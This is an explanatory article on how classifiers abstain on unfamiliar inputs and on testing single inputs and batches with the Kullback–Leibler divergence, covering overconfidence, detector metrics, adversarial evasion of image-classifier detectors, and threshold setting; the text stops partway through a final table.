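# Abstaining on Out-of-Distribution Inputs as a Defence, and the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Test

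## Unfamiliar inputs, abstention and Kullback–Leibler divergence

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as labelling a photograph "cat", "dog" or "horse". Developers train it on labelled examples, and it usually does well on new inputs that resemble them. On unfamiliar inputs, its answers can be worthless but look the same as good ones. Abstention is a defence in which the system scores how unfamiliar each input is and withholds its prediction when the score passes a threshold. One way to compute this score is with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a statistical measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers also use the KL divergence as a training objective, to make a classifier less certain about unfamiliar inputs.

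The idea of letting a classifier refuse to answer is much older than deep learning. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Chow and Hellman in 1970 and separates two reasons for refusing. An input may be ambiguous, like a handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9, or it may be novel, meaning too unlike anything in the training set. Abstention on unfamiliar inputs is meant for novel ones, but many of the scores used to trigger it also respond to ambiguity, so a refusal does not always show which of the two caused it.

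### What a classifier outputs

A neural classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. Logits of 4.5, 2.2 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "horse" become probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. These probabilities are the softmax output, and researchers call the largest, here 0.90, the confidence.

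A classifier's probabilities sum to one whatever the picture contains, so a classifier with only the classes cat, dog and horse will divide its probability among them even when the picture shows a teapot. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2024) give the example of a zip-code reader processing a page with a bug splattered across it. The reader can only spread its scores over the ten digits, because it has no "none of the above" option. They object to adding an eleventh class for non-digits because it would need training examples, and developers rarely have data that represent the whole range of things that are not digits.

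Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from a different distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for OOD detection, more precisely defines a distribution as OOD if nearly all of its probability lies where the reference distribution has almost none. For example, a car is OOD for an animal classifier. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a Chinese traffic sign seen by a vehicle built for the European market.

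Some inputs are harder to classify as in-distribution or out-of-distribution. A blurry photograph of a dog, or a street at night for a model trained on daytime images, comes from a shifted distribution, but the correct answer is still one of the model's classes. This is usually called covariate shift, while the appearance of new classes is called semantic shift. Zhang and colleagues count the blurry dog as in-distribution because a good classifier should still answer "dog". Hodge and colleagues, who write for safety engineers, want a monitor to detect both kinds of shift.

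Researchers also grade OOD data by how close it is to the training set. For a classifier of CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck), Zhang and colleagues use photographs of other objects as near-OOD data, and handwritten digits, textures and scenery as far-OOD data. With the thousand classes of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, they found closeness of meaning too hard to judge, so they sorted the test sets by how badly detectors did on them, which means that "near" partly means "difficult to detect".

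### Confidence far from the training data

A classifier's confidence often falls as inputs become less familiar, but not always. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and its confidence averaged 91%. They attribute this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small increases in the logits into large changes in the probabilities, so the output is rarely close to uniform.

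*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that confidence can climb even higher, approaching 1, in a large family of networks. These are networks of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Suppose an input x is scaled up to αx, with α growing. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the ray through x eventually enters one of them and never leaves. From there on each logit changes at its own constant rate, so the gap between the leading logit and the rest widens without limit. The softmax turns those gaps into ratios between probabilities, so the confidence tends to 1. Doubling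 the three logits in the example above raises the confidence from 0.90 to 0.99, and tripling them raises it to 0.999. The only condition is that no two classes share the same linear part, and in a trained network they hardly ever do.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) traces the problem to the edge of the training data. No examples lie beyond it to produce further boundaries, so the outermost regions extend indefinitely, and the network applies the same linear rule throughout each one. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant, does not help because a large enough α overcomes any fixed constant.

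The theorem relies on scaling inputs without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also found overconfidence on noise images within that range. They scaled up random noise until each network reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 1.5 on MNIST and 8.1 on CIFAR-10. When they then forced the scaled pixels back into the permitted range, ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence on 98.7% of the MNIST noise images and 99.9% of the CIFAR-10 ones. In radial basis function networks, by contrast, the logits depend on the distance to stored training points, and the output provably approaches equal probabilities far from the data.

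Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) report contrary evidence in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They tested networks on eight datasets with increasingly shifted inputs, such as rotated digits, corrupted photographs and sketches. The outputs drifted towards the best constant prediction the network could make without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the class frequencies of the training set. Their explanation is that unfamiliar inputs match the learned weights poorly, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's constant terms dominate.

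The two findings are compatible because scaling an input by α makes the internal signal grow without bound, while the shifts that Kang and colleagues studied make it shrink. A deployed system may receive either kind of input, and Kang and colleagues found exceptions to the drift, including deliberately manipulated inputs. Misplaced confidence can also have a cause unrelated to distance. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) cites a 2021 argument by Pearce and colleagues that overlap in the final layer matters more than extrapolation. If the final layer represents a teapot and a cat with nearly the same numbers, no score computed from the output can distinguish them.

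### Answering or abstaining

In this defence, a detector computes a score S(x) for how unfamiliar an input x is. If S(x) reaches the threshold λ, the system abstains; otherwise it returns the classifier's answer. After an abstention, something else has to take over, such as a human expert (Hendrickx and colleagues), a second set of sensors (Hein and colleagues) or a safe fallback mode (Hodge and colleagues). Researchers pay less attention to this last stage than to the score, but a car that abstains on a road sign must still decide how to drive.

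The score can come from a separate model that screens inputs before they reach the classifier, or from the classifier's own output. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a separate screen works with any classifier and saves computation, but doesn't use information about the classifier's mistakes. A score taken from the classifier's output is only as reliable as the confidence measure used to compute it.

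To illustrate how researchers grade a detector, suppose 20 ID inputs receive unfamiliarity scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and five OOD inputs receive 10.5, 18.5, 25, 30 and 40.

- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input scores as more unfamiliar than a random ID input. There are 100 possible pairs here, and the OOD input scores higher in 10 + 18 + 20 + 20 + 20 = 88 of them, so the AUROC is 88%. Chance is 50% and perfection 100%.
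- FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Accepting scores up to 19 lets in 19 of the 20 ID inputs, and with them the OOD inputs at 10.5 and 18.5. Two of five gives an FPR95 of 40%.
- Coverage is the share of inputs that get an answer. At the same threshold it is 21 out of 25, or 84%. Two of those 21 answers are bound to be wrong if the OOD inputs belong to classes missing from the list.

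Published values of FPR95 are not always comparable, because papers define it differently. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs refused when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the example, that means catching all five OOD inputs, which also means refusing ten of the 20 ID inputs. The same scores therefore give an FPR95 of 50% instead of 40%.

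AUROC has a limitation too, because it doesn't account for how rare OOD inputs are. If one input in a thousand is OOD, the same detector at the same threshold refuses about 50 ordinary inputs per thousand and catches 60% of the OOD ones. It therefore makes more than 80 needless refusals for every useful one.

AUROC depends only on how inputs are ranked. The digit classifier with 91% confidence on noise had an AUROC of 90% on that noise, because real digits mostly received even higher confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that the maximum softmax probability is a poor guide to the chance of being right but a decent baseline for detection. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 85.2% for this baseline on far-OOD images and 76.0% on near-OOD ones.

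### Inputs that somebody has altered

The out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs discussed so far were not meant to fool the system. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a model err. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) treats adversarial examples as a different problem from OOD inputs because they are crafted to deceive. The difference matters for a detector because an attacker can search for its weak points.

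For a classifier that reads handwritten digits, a letter "A" mixed in by mistake is an OOD input that nobody tampered with. If someone adjusts the pixels of that "A" until the detector accepts it as familiar, the attack is called evasion. If someone instead adjusts a genuine 5 until the classifier answers 6, the input was familiar to begin with, so the classifier was right to answer but chose the wrong class.

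Evasion can defeat a detector that does well on unaltered inputs. Hein and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with a standard penalty on large weights and tested it on smoothed noise. The AUROC was 99.8%, and average confidence on the noise was 46%, about half what Hendrycks and Gimpel had found with a different network and different noise. Hein and colleagues then altered each noise image to raise the confidence, changing every pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Average confidence rose to 100%, and the AUROC fell to 3.1%. An AUROC that far below 50% means that the detector almost always ranked the altered noise as more familiar than real digits, even though the noise still looked nothing like digits.

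Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered photographs so heavily that a person could no longer recognise them, but the model still gave them their original, correct labels. Detectors based on confidence, or on a related quantity called energy, caught none of the altered photographs. A detector that measured distance among the network's internal features caught all of them until an attacker designed the alterations to evade that detector too.

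OOD detection based on confidence may fail to catch a doctored image, such as the genuine 5 turned into a 6, even if the doctoring makes the image atypical. On adversarial versions of CIFAR-10 test images, the ordinary network of Hein and colleagues had an average confidence of 100%, against 95% on the untouched images. The AUROC for telling the two apart by confidence was 3.4%, and a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images accepted all of the adversarial ones.

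Geometry explains part of this. Real images fill only a thin surface, the data manifold, within the space of all possible pixel patterns. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly, using letters from 1,000 fonts, shifted and rotated at random. Ordinary adversarial examples left the manifold almost at a right angle, and the nearest point on it was nearly always the original image. Their distance from the data was therefore about the size of the alteration, which the attacker had deliberately kept small. Such an image is OOD in the strict sense, with zero probability under the training distribution. A sufficiently fine measure could in principle flag it, but a detector tuned to tell photographs from noise would not necessarily do so.

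Some adversarial examples stay on the surface where the data lie. Stutz and colleagues made them by changing the shift and rotation of a letter instead of its individual pixels. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) uses a toy dataset whose points lie on a sphere. The attack moves a point along the sphere until the classifier errs, so the new point is as legitimate a member of the data as the original. Measuring distance from the data surface cannot detect such examples, because their distance is zero.

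### Kullback–Leibler divergence

Three quantities from information theory recur throughout the subject. Let P and Q be probability distributions over the same classes, with entries p and q.

The entropy of P, H(P) = −Σ p log p, measures how spread out P is. With natural logarithms, the softmax output P = (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.36, while the uniform distribution Q = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) has the maximum entropy for three classes, log 3 ≈ 1.10.

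The cross-entropy, H(P, Q) = −Σ p log q, is the average of −log q when outcomes follow P, and is the usual training loss for classifiers. When P assigns probability 1 to the correct label, the cross-entropy reduces to the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives that label. Minimising it pushes that probability towards 1 on the training examples but does not directly constrain anything else.

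The KL divergence is the difference between the two:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p log(p/q) = H(P, Q) − H(P).

It is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it in 1951 as the average information, per observation from P, for telling P from Q. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because the order of the arguments matters:

| | Cat | Dog | Horse | Sum |
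|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Q | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Terms of D(P‖Q) | 0.894 | −0.118 | −0.035 | 0.741 |
| Terms of D(Q‖P) | −0.331 | 0.436 | 1.169 | 1.274 |

The "horse" column accounts for most of the gap. P and Q disagree there by a factor of 33, but D(P‖Q) weights the disagreement by P's 0.01 and D(Q‖P) weights it by Q's one third. If nearly all of the remaining "horse" probability moves to "dog", making P (0.90, 0.0999, 0.0001), D(P‖Q) rises only to 0.77 while D(Q‖P) more than doubles, to 2.77. If the "horse" probability is exactly zero, D(Q‖P) is infinite. So "the KL divergence from uniform" doesn't fully describe a score or a training loss unless the author gives the direction. When Q is uniform, D(P‖Q) equals log 3 minus the entropy of P, so ranking outputs by it is the same as ranking them by entropy.

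"KL test" is also ambiguous, because it can mean either of two procedures. One counts how often each kind of value occurs in a batch of inputs and rejects the whole batch if those frequencies diverge too far from the training distribution. Statisticians call this Hoeffding's test. The other measures how far the softmax output for a single input diverges from a reference output, such as the uniform distribution or the classifier's typical output for that class. The batch test compares distributions over inputs or their features, while the single-input test compares distributions over class labels, so they fail in different ways. The batch test can miss one letter "A" among ninety-nine ordinary digits, because the overall frequencies still look normal. The single-input test can miss a noise image that the classifier labels as one digit with 91% probability, because an ordinary digit can produce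 the same softmax output.

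## Testing a batch of inputs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence

The batch form of the KL test compares category frequencies. Wassily Hoeffding worked out its theory in 1965 for data with a finite number of categories. Photographs have no built-in categories, so a monitor for an image classifier has to assign them, most simply by using the classifier's predicted labels. The test can then detect a change in the inputs only if the change alters how often the classifier gives each label.

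### Hoeffding's test

Let P be the expected frequencies over N categories, which a developer estimates from a large set of ID inputs, and let F be the frequencies observed in a batch of n inputs. Hoeffding's test computes D(F‖P) and raises an alarm if the result reaches a threshold η.

Unnikrishnan, Huang and colleagues (2009) show in *Universal and Composite Hypothesis Testing via Mismatched Divergence* that the statistic comes from a likelihood ratio. If an analyst suspects that the inputs come from some other distribution Q, they can divide the probability of the batch under Q by its probability under P. The logarithm of that ratio, divided by n, is Σ F log(Q/P). But the analyst does not know Q, so Hoeffding's test uses whichever Q makes the batch most probable. The average log-probability of the batch under Q is Σ F log Q, which equals −H(F) − D(F‖Q). Only D(F‖Q) depends on Q, and it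 is smallest when Q equals F. Substituting F for Q in the log ratio gives Σ F log(F/P), which is D(F‖P). The statistic therefore measures how much better the best-fitting distribution explains the batch than P does.

### Setting the threshold

Even an ordinary batch rarely matches P exactly, so the developer has to set η high enough to allow for chance. Unnikrishnan and colleagues give the standard result that if the inputs are independent draws from P and n is large, 2n·D(F‖P) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with N−1 degrees of freedom. This is the distribution of a sum of N−1 squared independent standard normal variables. There are N−1 of them because the last frequency follows from the others. To get a false-alarm rate of 5%, the developer finds the value that a variable with this distribution exceeds 5% of the time and sets η to that value divided by 2n.

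Take a classifier with ten classes that are equally common in ordinary use, and batches of 200. The chi-squared distribution with nine degrees of freedom exceeds 16.92 with probability 5%, so η = 16.92/400, or about 0.042 nats (a nat is the unit of divergence when logarithms are natural). Now suppose that "cat" rises from 10% of the labels to 20% and the other nine classes share the remaining 80% equally. The divergence is

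0.2 log(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.9) ≈ 0.139 − 0.094 ≈ 0.044,

which is just enough for an alarm.

With batches of 50, the threshold rises to 0.169, so the same frequencies, which still score 0.044, do not raise an alarm. An ordinary batch of 50 has an average divergence of about 0.09 by chance alone. With a batch of one, F is 1 for a single class and 0 for the rest, and the divergence is log 10 ≈ 2.30 whichever class that is. A genuine 5 and a letter "A" that the classifier takes for a 4 therefore get the same score, so scores for single inputs use the whole softmax output instead of the label.

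Real batches also vary around the shifted frequencies. If cats make up 20% of the inputs, the chi-squared approximation implies that the test misses the shift in about one in six batches of 200 inputs and about three in four batches of 50.

An older way of setting η uses Sanov's theorem, which gives the rate at which an unusual batch becomes less probable as n grows. The theorem suggests a false-alarm rate of about exp(−nη), and so a threshold of log(1/0.05)/n for a 5% rate. In the example that is 0.015, below the average divergence of an ordinary batch of 200 (about 0.0225), so the test would raise an alarm on roughly three ordinary batches in four. The approximation keeps the exponential but drops a factor in front of it. Unnikrishnan and colleagues note that this factor grows like n to the power (N−3)/2, which is n to the power 3.5 for ten categories. The Sanov threshold doesn't depend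 on N, although chance produces larger divergences when there are more categories. In a simulation with 20 equally likely categories, they found the chi-squared approximation far closer to the true false-alarm rate.

*An Improved Composite Hypothesis Test for Markov Models* (Zhang and Paschalidis, 2015) shows how the choice of threshold affects a monitor on a small simulated computer network. For 500 of the simulation's 7,000 seconds, one user's rate of access suddenly rose to ten times its normal level. The monitor compared each 400-second window of traffic with normal traffic, at a nominal false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. It flagged every window, including the normal ones, when it used the Sanov threshold, but only the anomaly when it used a threshold based on reasoning similar to that behind the chi-squared result.

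Their version of the test also handles inputs that depend on one another, which the chi-squared result doesn't allow for. It treats the traffic as a Markov chain, a process in which each state depends only on the one before, and counts pairs of consecutive observations instead of single ones. A classifier that processes video needs an adjustment like this. Two hundred consecutive frames may show the same cat, and a test that treats them as independent will raise a false alarm.

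### How fast missed alarms become rare

The main theoretical argument for the KL divergence concerns missed alarms. Suppose first that the analyst knows both P and the shifted distribution Q. Among all tests whose false-alarm rate stays below some fixed ε, let β be the lowest achievable probability of missing the shift. The Chernoff–Stein lemma states that

−(1/n) log β → D(P‖Q) as n grows,

so the best possible miss rate shrinks roughly like exp(−n·D(P‖Q)). The rate is the same for every ε between 0 and 1, as *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) stress. Tolerating more false alarms does not make misses disappear at a faster exponential rate. The lectures also give a result of Hoeffding's about the opposite demand. If the developer wants false alarms to vanish exponentially too, the misses become more common, and past a certain point they approach certainty.

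Hoeffding's test achieves the Chernoff–Stein rate without knowing Q. *Asymptotically Optimal Tests for One- and Two-Sample Problems* (Grootveld, Chen and Gandikota, 2026) gives a short geometric proof. As n grows, the threshold can shrink in proportion to (log n)/n, so the set of frequencies that pass the test shrinks towards P. The test then misses a batch from Q only if the batch's frequencies are almost exactly P, which by Sanov's theorem has a probability of about exp(−n·D(P‖Q)). This is also why P, the expected frequencies, is the second argument of the divergence in the test statistic but the first in the miss rate.

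For batches of practical size the lemma is far too optimistic. In the cat example D(P‖Q) is 0.037, which for 200 inputs suggests a miss rate below one in a thousand, when the real figure is about one in six. Harsha, Ravi and Koch (2022) derive the next term in *Second-Order Asymptotics of Hoeffding-Like Hypothesis Tests*:

−log β ≈ n·D(P‖Q) − √(n·V·c).

Here V is the variance of log(P/Q) under P, and c is the chi-squared value used for the threshold, 16.92 in the example. The subtracted term is larger than the first until n reaches about 740, so the formula gives no guarantee for smaller batches. Harsha and colleagues also prove that a family of other divergences gives the same two terms when used in place of KL. Using KL rather than another member of the family therefore matters less than the batch size and the categories.

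### Too many categories, or none

For an ordinary batch of n inputs sorted into N categories, the divergence that arises by chance averages about (N−1)/2n, with a variance of about (N−1)/2n². Both grow with the number of categories. Unnikrishnan and colleagues point out that a higher threshold can offset the larger average, but not the larger variance, and that this variance hides real shifts. They judge the test impractical for very large N.

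The chi-squared approximation also fails when categories are nearly empty. The MIT notes *The χ2 Test of Simple and Composite Hypotheses* give the usual rule that every category should have an expected count of at least five. Ten equally common classes therefore need at least 50 inputs, and ImageNet's thousand classes need at least 5,000. Sun and Lampert ran into this problem in *KS(conf)* when they applied Pearson's chi-squared test to the predicted labels of ImageNet classifiers, in batches of up to 1,000. Pearson's statistic is close to 2n times the KL divergence when the shift is small. The test gave far more false alarms than its nominal rate, and they dropped it from the rest of their experiments.

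One remedy is to merge categories. If the monitor counts only "cat" and "not cat", there is one degree of freedom, and the threshold for 50 inputs falls from 0.169 to 0.038. The divergence of the shifted batch is still 0.044, so the monitor now raises an alarm. However, somebody has to guess beforehand that cats are the class to watch. The mismatched divergence of Unnikrishnan and colleagues makes a similar trade-off more flexibly. It considers only rival distributions from a family with d adjustable parameters, so the variance grows with d instead of N, but it is less sensitive to shifts outside the family.

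Continuous measurements, such as confidence scores or pixel values, have no categories. A batch of them is a finite set of points, and a continuous distribution gives any single point probability zero, so the KL divergence between the batch and the distribution is meaningless. Even when both distributions are fully known, a tiny change to one can make the divergence infinite. Yang and Chen (2017), in *Robust Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Universal Hypothesis Testing for Continuous Distributions*, show this by mixing a small share of another distribution into P. If that other distribution puts weight where P has none, the divergence of the mixture from P is infinite, however small the share. They instead measure the divergence to the nearest distribution within a small tolerance of P, which keeps the result finite and makes it change smoothly.

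Most practical monitors sort the values into bins instead, which loses some detail. Zhang and Paschalidis, for instance, reduced flow size to two levels in their first scenario.

### Comparing two samples

So far we have assumed that P is known exactly, but a developer has only a finite sample of ordinary inputs. The two-sample version of the test therefore compares the observed frequencies in that sample with those in the batch. Grootveld and colleagues prove that raising an alarm whenever the KL divergence between the two sets of frequencies exceeds a slowly shrinking threshold achieves the best possible rate for missed alarms. They also show that no test can beat this rate without its false-alarm rate approaching 100% for some distribution.

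The Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on which sample comes first, although the order shouldn't matter for this problem. If a class occurs in the first sample but not in the second, the divergence is infinite and the test raises an alarm. With ten classes and 200 inputs, this almost never happens by chance, but with a thousand classes it happens every time. Grootveld and colleagues find that both orders give the same rate in the limit, and that using the smaller of the two divergences produces fewer false alarms.

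The optimal rate is lower when P is unknown. If the two samples are the same size, the rate depends on the Rényi divergence of order ½, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. In the cat example, the rate is 0.020 nats per monitored input, compared with 0.037 when P is known. A developer can recover most of the difference by collecting a much larger reference sample, which is usually easy to do before deployment.

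A second practical problem is that repeated testing produces false alarms. A monitor that runs a 5% test every hour will average more than one a day, even if nothing changes. Ramdas (2026), in *Log-optimal two-sample testing by betting*, constructs a two-sample test that an analyst can check after every input. The test starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and observes the inputs in pairs, one from each source. Before each pair, a predictor that has learned from earlier pairs estimates the probability g(z) that an input z comes from the first source. After the pair (x, y) arrives, the test multiplies the stake by 4·g(x)·(1 − g(y)).

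If the sources are identical, g averages the same value a on both, so the expected multiplier is 4a(1−a), which is at most 1. The stake therefore cannot grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so an alarm set at 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely. If the sources differ, the stake grows exponentially. When the reference sample is much larger than the monitored one, the growth rate per monitored input approaches D(Q‖P), where Q is the shifted distribution. At the cat example's 0.044 nats, reaching 20 would take about 67 inputs if the predictor were perfect from the start, and more in practice because it has to learn. Ramdas's construction also covers continuous data, either by dividing the space into ever finer cells or by using kernels, which measure the similarity of two inputs.

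### Batch tests that do not use KL

Sun and Lampert wanted a monitor that works with any classifier's confidence scores. They rejected the KL divergence because it cannot be estimated reliably from a finite batch of such scores without further assumptions, and because it may be infinite. Their method, KS(conf), uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which needs no bins. During calibration it records the confidence scores of ordinary inputs. In operation it replaces each new score with its rank among the recorded ones, scaled to between 0 and 1. If nothing has changed, 20% of a batch should fall below 0.2, half below 0.5, and so on. The statistic is the largest gap between these expected shares and the actual ones. For batches of 200 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the method raises an alarm when the gap exceeds about 0.096, regardless of the number of classes.

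They tested KS(conf) on five ImageNet classifiers, with photographs of ten animal species missing from ImageNet, with video frames, and with one image repeated as if the camera had frozen. The confidence score of a single image was of little use for detecting the new animals, with AUROCs between 54% and 64%. With batches of 1,000 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, KS(conf) detected all 15 kinds of shift every time. A simpler test, which looked for a drop in average confidence, completely missed four of the ten species when each appeared alone, including the bobcat, on which the classifiers were more confident than on ordinary images. KS(conf) needed about 30 inputs to detect a frozen image, and between 1,000 and 5,000 to detect a mixture of all ten new species.

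*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, by Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), applies batch tests to deliberate attacks. Their test examines the inputs before they reach a classifier. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which finds the smooth function whose average differs most between two samples and measures that difference. They also measured the energy distance, a related quantity that rose with the discrepancy for most attacks. Their data were handwritten digits, Android apps and medical measurements. They counted an attack as detected at a given batch size only if the test rejected the altered inputs at the 5% level in all 200 repetitions.

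Fifty altered inputs were often enough for the test to detect an attack. It needed only 10 for an attack on a support vector machine (a simpler kind of classifier), and 100 for an attack that changed only a few pixels of each digit. It never reliably detected an attack on decision trees that altered about one pixel per digit, although that was enough to change the classifier's answer. So the test responds to the size of the alteration, which doesn't always match the harm it does.

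Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot identify which inputs in a batch are hostile, so they retrained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. On digits, the extra class caught 99.9% of the examples from one attack and 84% of those from another when the training data included the same attack. A network trained only on the first attack caught fewer than 10% of the examples from the second. This result supports Rudner and Toner's objection to a "none of the above" class.

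### Diluted attacks and unchanged frequencies

An attacker can evade a batch test by sending only a few hostile inputs among many ordinary ones. Suppose a share ε of the batch is hostile and those inputs fall into the categories with frequencies R. The batch as a whole then follows (1−ε)P + εR. For small departures from P, as Harsha and colleagues set out, the KL divergence is about half the chi-squared distance, which is a sum of squared differences. Each difference is proportional to ε, so

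D ≈ (ε²/2) Σ (r − p)²/p.

Halving the hostile share cuts the divergence to about a quarter of its value. The table continues the example of ten equally common classes, with every hostile input receiving the same label. It gives the batch size at which the divergence reaches the 5% threshold.

| Hostile share | Divergence (nats) | Batch size needed | Hostile inputs in that batch |
|---|---|---|---|
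| 20% | 0.128 | 66 | 13 |
| 10% | 0.037 | 231 | 23 |
| 5% | 0.010 | 844 | 42 |
| 1% | 0.0004 | about 19,300 | 193 |

An attacker who keeps hostile inputs to 1% of the total can therefore get nearly 200 of them through before the test reaches the threshold. Grosse and colleagues observed the same weakness in their kernel test, which became less likely to reject a batch as the share of ordinary inputs in it rose. Sun and Lampert mixed photographs of new animals with ordinary ImageNet photographs and found that even the easiest species to detect went undetected below some critical share.

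The exception is a category that ordinary inputs rarely fall into. The formula divides by p, so a hostile input counts for far more in a category with an expected frequency of one in a thousand than in a common one. If the expected frequency is zero, a single input makes the divergence infinite. A monitor can use this by including categories for things that should never happen, such as an entirely black image, although an attacker will try to avoid those categories.

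The test also can't detect any change that leaves the category frequencies the same. If someone alters ten 5s so that the classifier labels them 6, and ten 6s so that it labels them 5, the label counts stay the same, though all twenty labels are wrong. A larger batch doesn't help, because the divergence itself is zero. Nor can the test detect letters if a digit classifier happens to assign them to the ten digits in the usual proportions.

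KS(conf) similarly misses changes that barely affect the distribution of confidence scores. Sun and Lampert mirrored 100,000 test images horizontally, and the test did not detect the change in any of the five classifiers, even with batches of 10,000. Mirroring may not matter for a photograph of a cat, but it reverses the meaning of a road sign with an arrow. When they replaced 80% of the pixels with random black and white dots, the confidence scores of the most accurate network looked almost normal, and detection took batches of 1,000. That network tended to label the noisy images "window screen", so counting its labels would have revealed the problem from far fewer images, and a monitor that tracks both labels and confidence can detect more kinds of change than one that tracks only one of them.

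### Acting on a batch alarm

Developers mostly use the KL divergence on batches to watch for drift, a gradual change in the inputs after deployment. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists it for this purpose and for helping to detect "adversarial conditions". The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, states that it does not vet the entries. The case for using the divergence to detect drift is much stronger, because drift tends to affect a large share of the inputs and nobody is trying to hide it.

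A batch alarm is evidence that the mix of inputs has changed, but it doesn't show that the classifier's answers are wrong. If a shelter takes in more cats one week, the label frequencies shift, and every label may still be correct. Very large batches make the problem worse, because Sun and Lampert note that their test, KS(conf), will detect any difference, however trivial, if the batch is large enough. They designed it to alert a human operator without changing the classifier's answers, partly because they expected practitioners to accept such a system more readily. They also put great weight on a low false-alarm rate, since operators who receive too many false alarms start to ignore them or switch the monitor off.

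Withholding a whole batch means refusing good inputs along with bad ones. If 10% of the inputs are adversarial, the system refuses nine good inputs for every bad one. If none are, a 5% false-alarm rate still reduces coverage by 5%. The system must also either delay all its answers until the batch is complete or accept that some have already gone out. Withholding the batch is reasonable when the fault affects every input, as with a frozen or badly exposed camera, or when a wrong answer does far more harm than a late one. In other cases, the alarm is a better reason to call in a person, switch to a safe fallback mode, or lower the threshold at which a single-input detector abstains. The alarm does not identify which inputs to refuse, although there are ways to estimate how much each one contributed to the divergence.

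We can conclude even less from the absence of an alarm. A batch of 200 inputs that includes two hostile ones will almost always pass, at the usual rate for ordinary batches, and the system will answer both hostile inputs.

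## Scoring a single prediction against a reference distribution

The single-input KL test scores each input by the KL divergence between the classifier's softmax output p and a reference distribution. The simplest reference is the uniform distribution u, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. Familiar inputs usually produce a concentrated output, so the system abstains when the divergence from u is small.

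### Divergence from the uniform distribution

Substituting 1/K for every entry of u gives

D(p‖u) = Σ p log(K·p) = log K + Σ p log p = log K − H(p),

because the entries of p sum to one. The score is zero for a uniform output and reaches its maximum, log K, when one class has all the probability. Abstaining when D(p‖u) falls below t is the same as abstaining when the entropy exceeds log K − t, so papers that score inputs by "softmax entropy" use the same detector.

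Reversing the arguments gives a different detector:

D(u‖p) = −log K − (1/K) Σ log p.

Here every class has equal weight, so the classes with the smallest probabilities dominate the score, as "horse" did in the three-class example. The table compares the two directions for a ten-class classifier, where log K is 2.30.

| Softmax output | Largest probability | D(p‖u) | D(u‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated: one class at 0.91, nine at 0.01 | 0.91 | 1.80 | 1.85 |
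| Scattered: one class at 0.5, nine at 0.056 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Tied: two classes at 0.5, eight at 0 | 0.5 | 1.61 | infinite |
| Nearly tied: two classes at 0.496, eight at 0.001 | 0.496 | 1.55 | 3.36 |

The scattered and tied outputs have the same largest probability, but D(p‖u) is three times as high for the tie. Abstaining when confidence is below 60% rejects both outputs, while abstaining when D(p‖u) is below 1 nat rejects only the scattered one. If the tie comes from a handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9, the KL rule correctly accepts the input as familiar, but the classifier's answer still has only an even chance of being correct.

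D(u‖p) ranks the near-tie well above the concentrated output only because eight of its probabilities are 0.001 instead of 0.01. That difference rarely matters to the classifier's users, so D(p‖u) is usually the more sensible direct score.

### The maximum-softmax baseline

The usual baseline is simpler than either divergence. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the largest softmax probability as the score and abstained when it was low. This method needs no retraining and no examples of unfamiliar inputs. They ran ordinary test data and data from other sources through the same classifier and compared the scores.

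| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC | Average confidence on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
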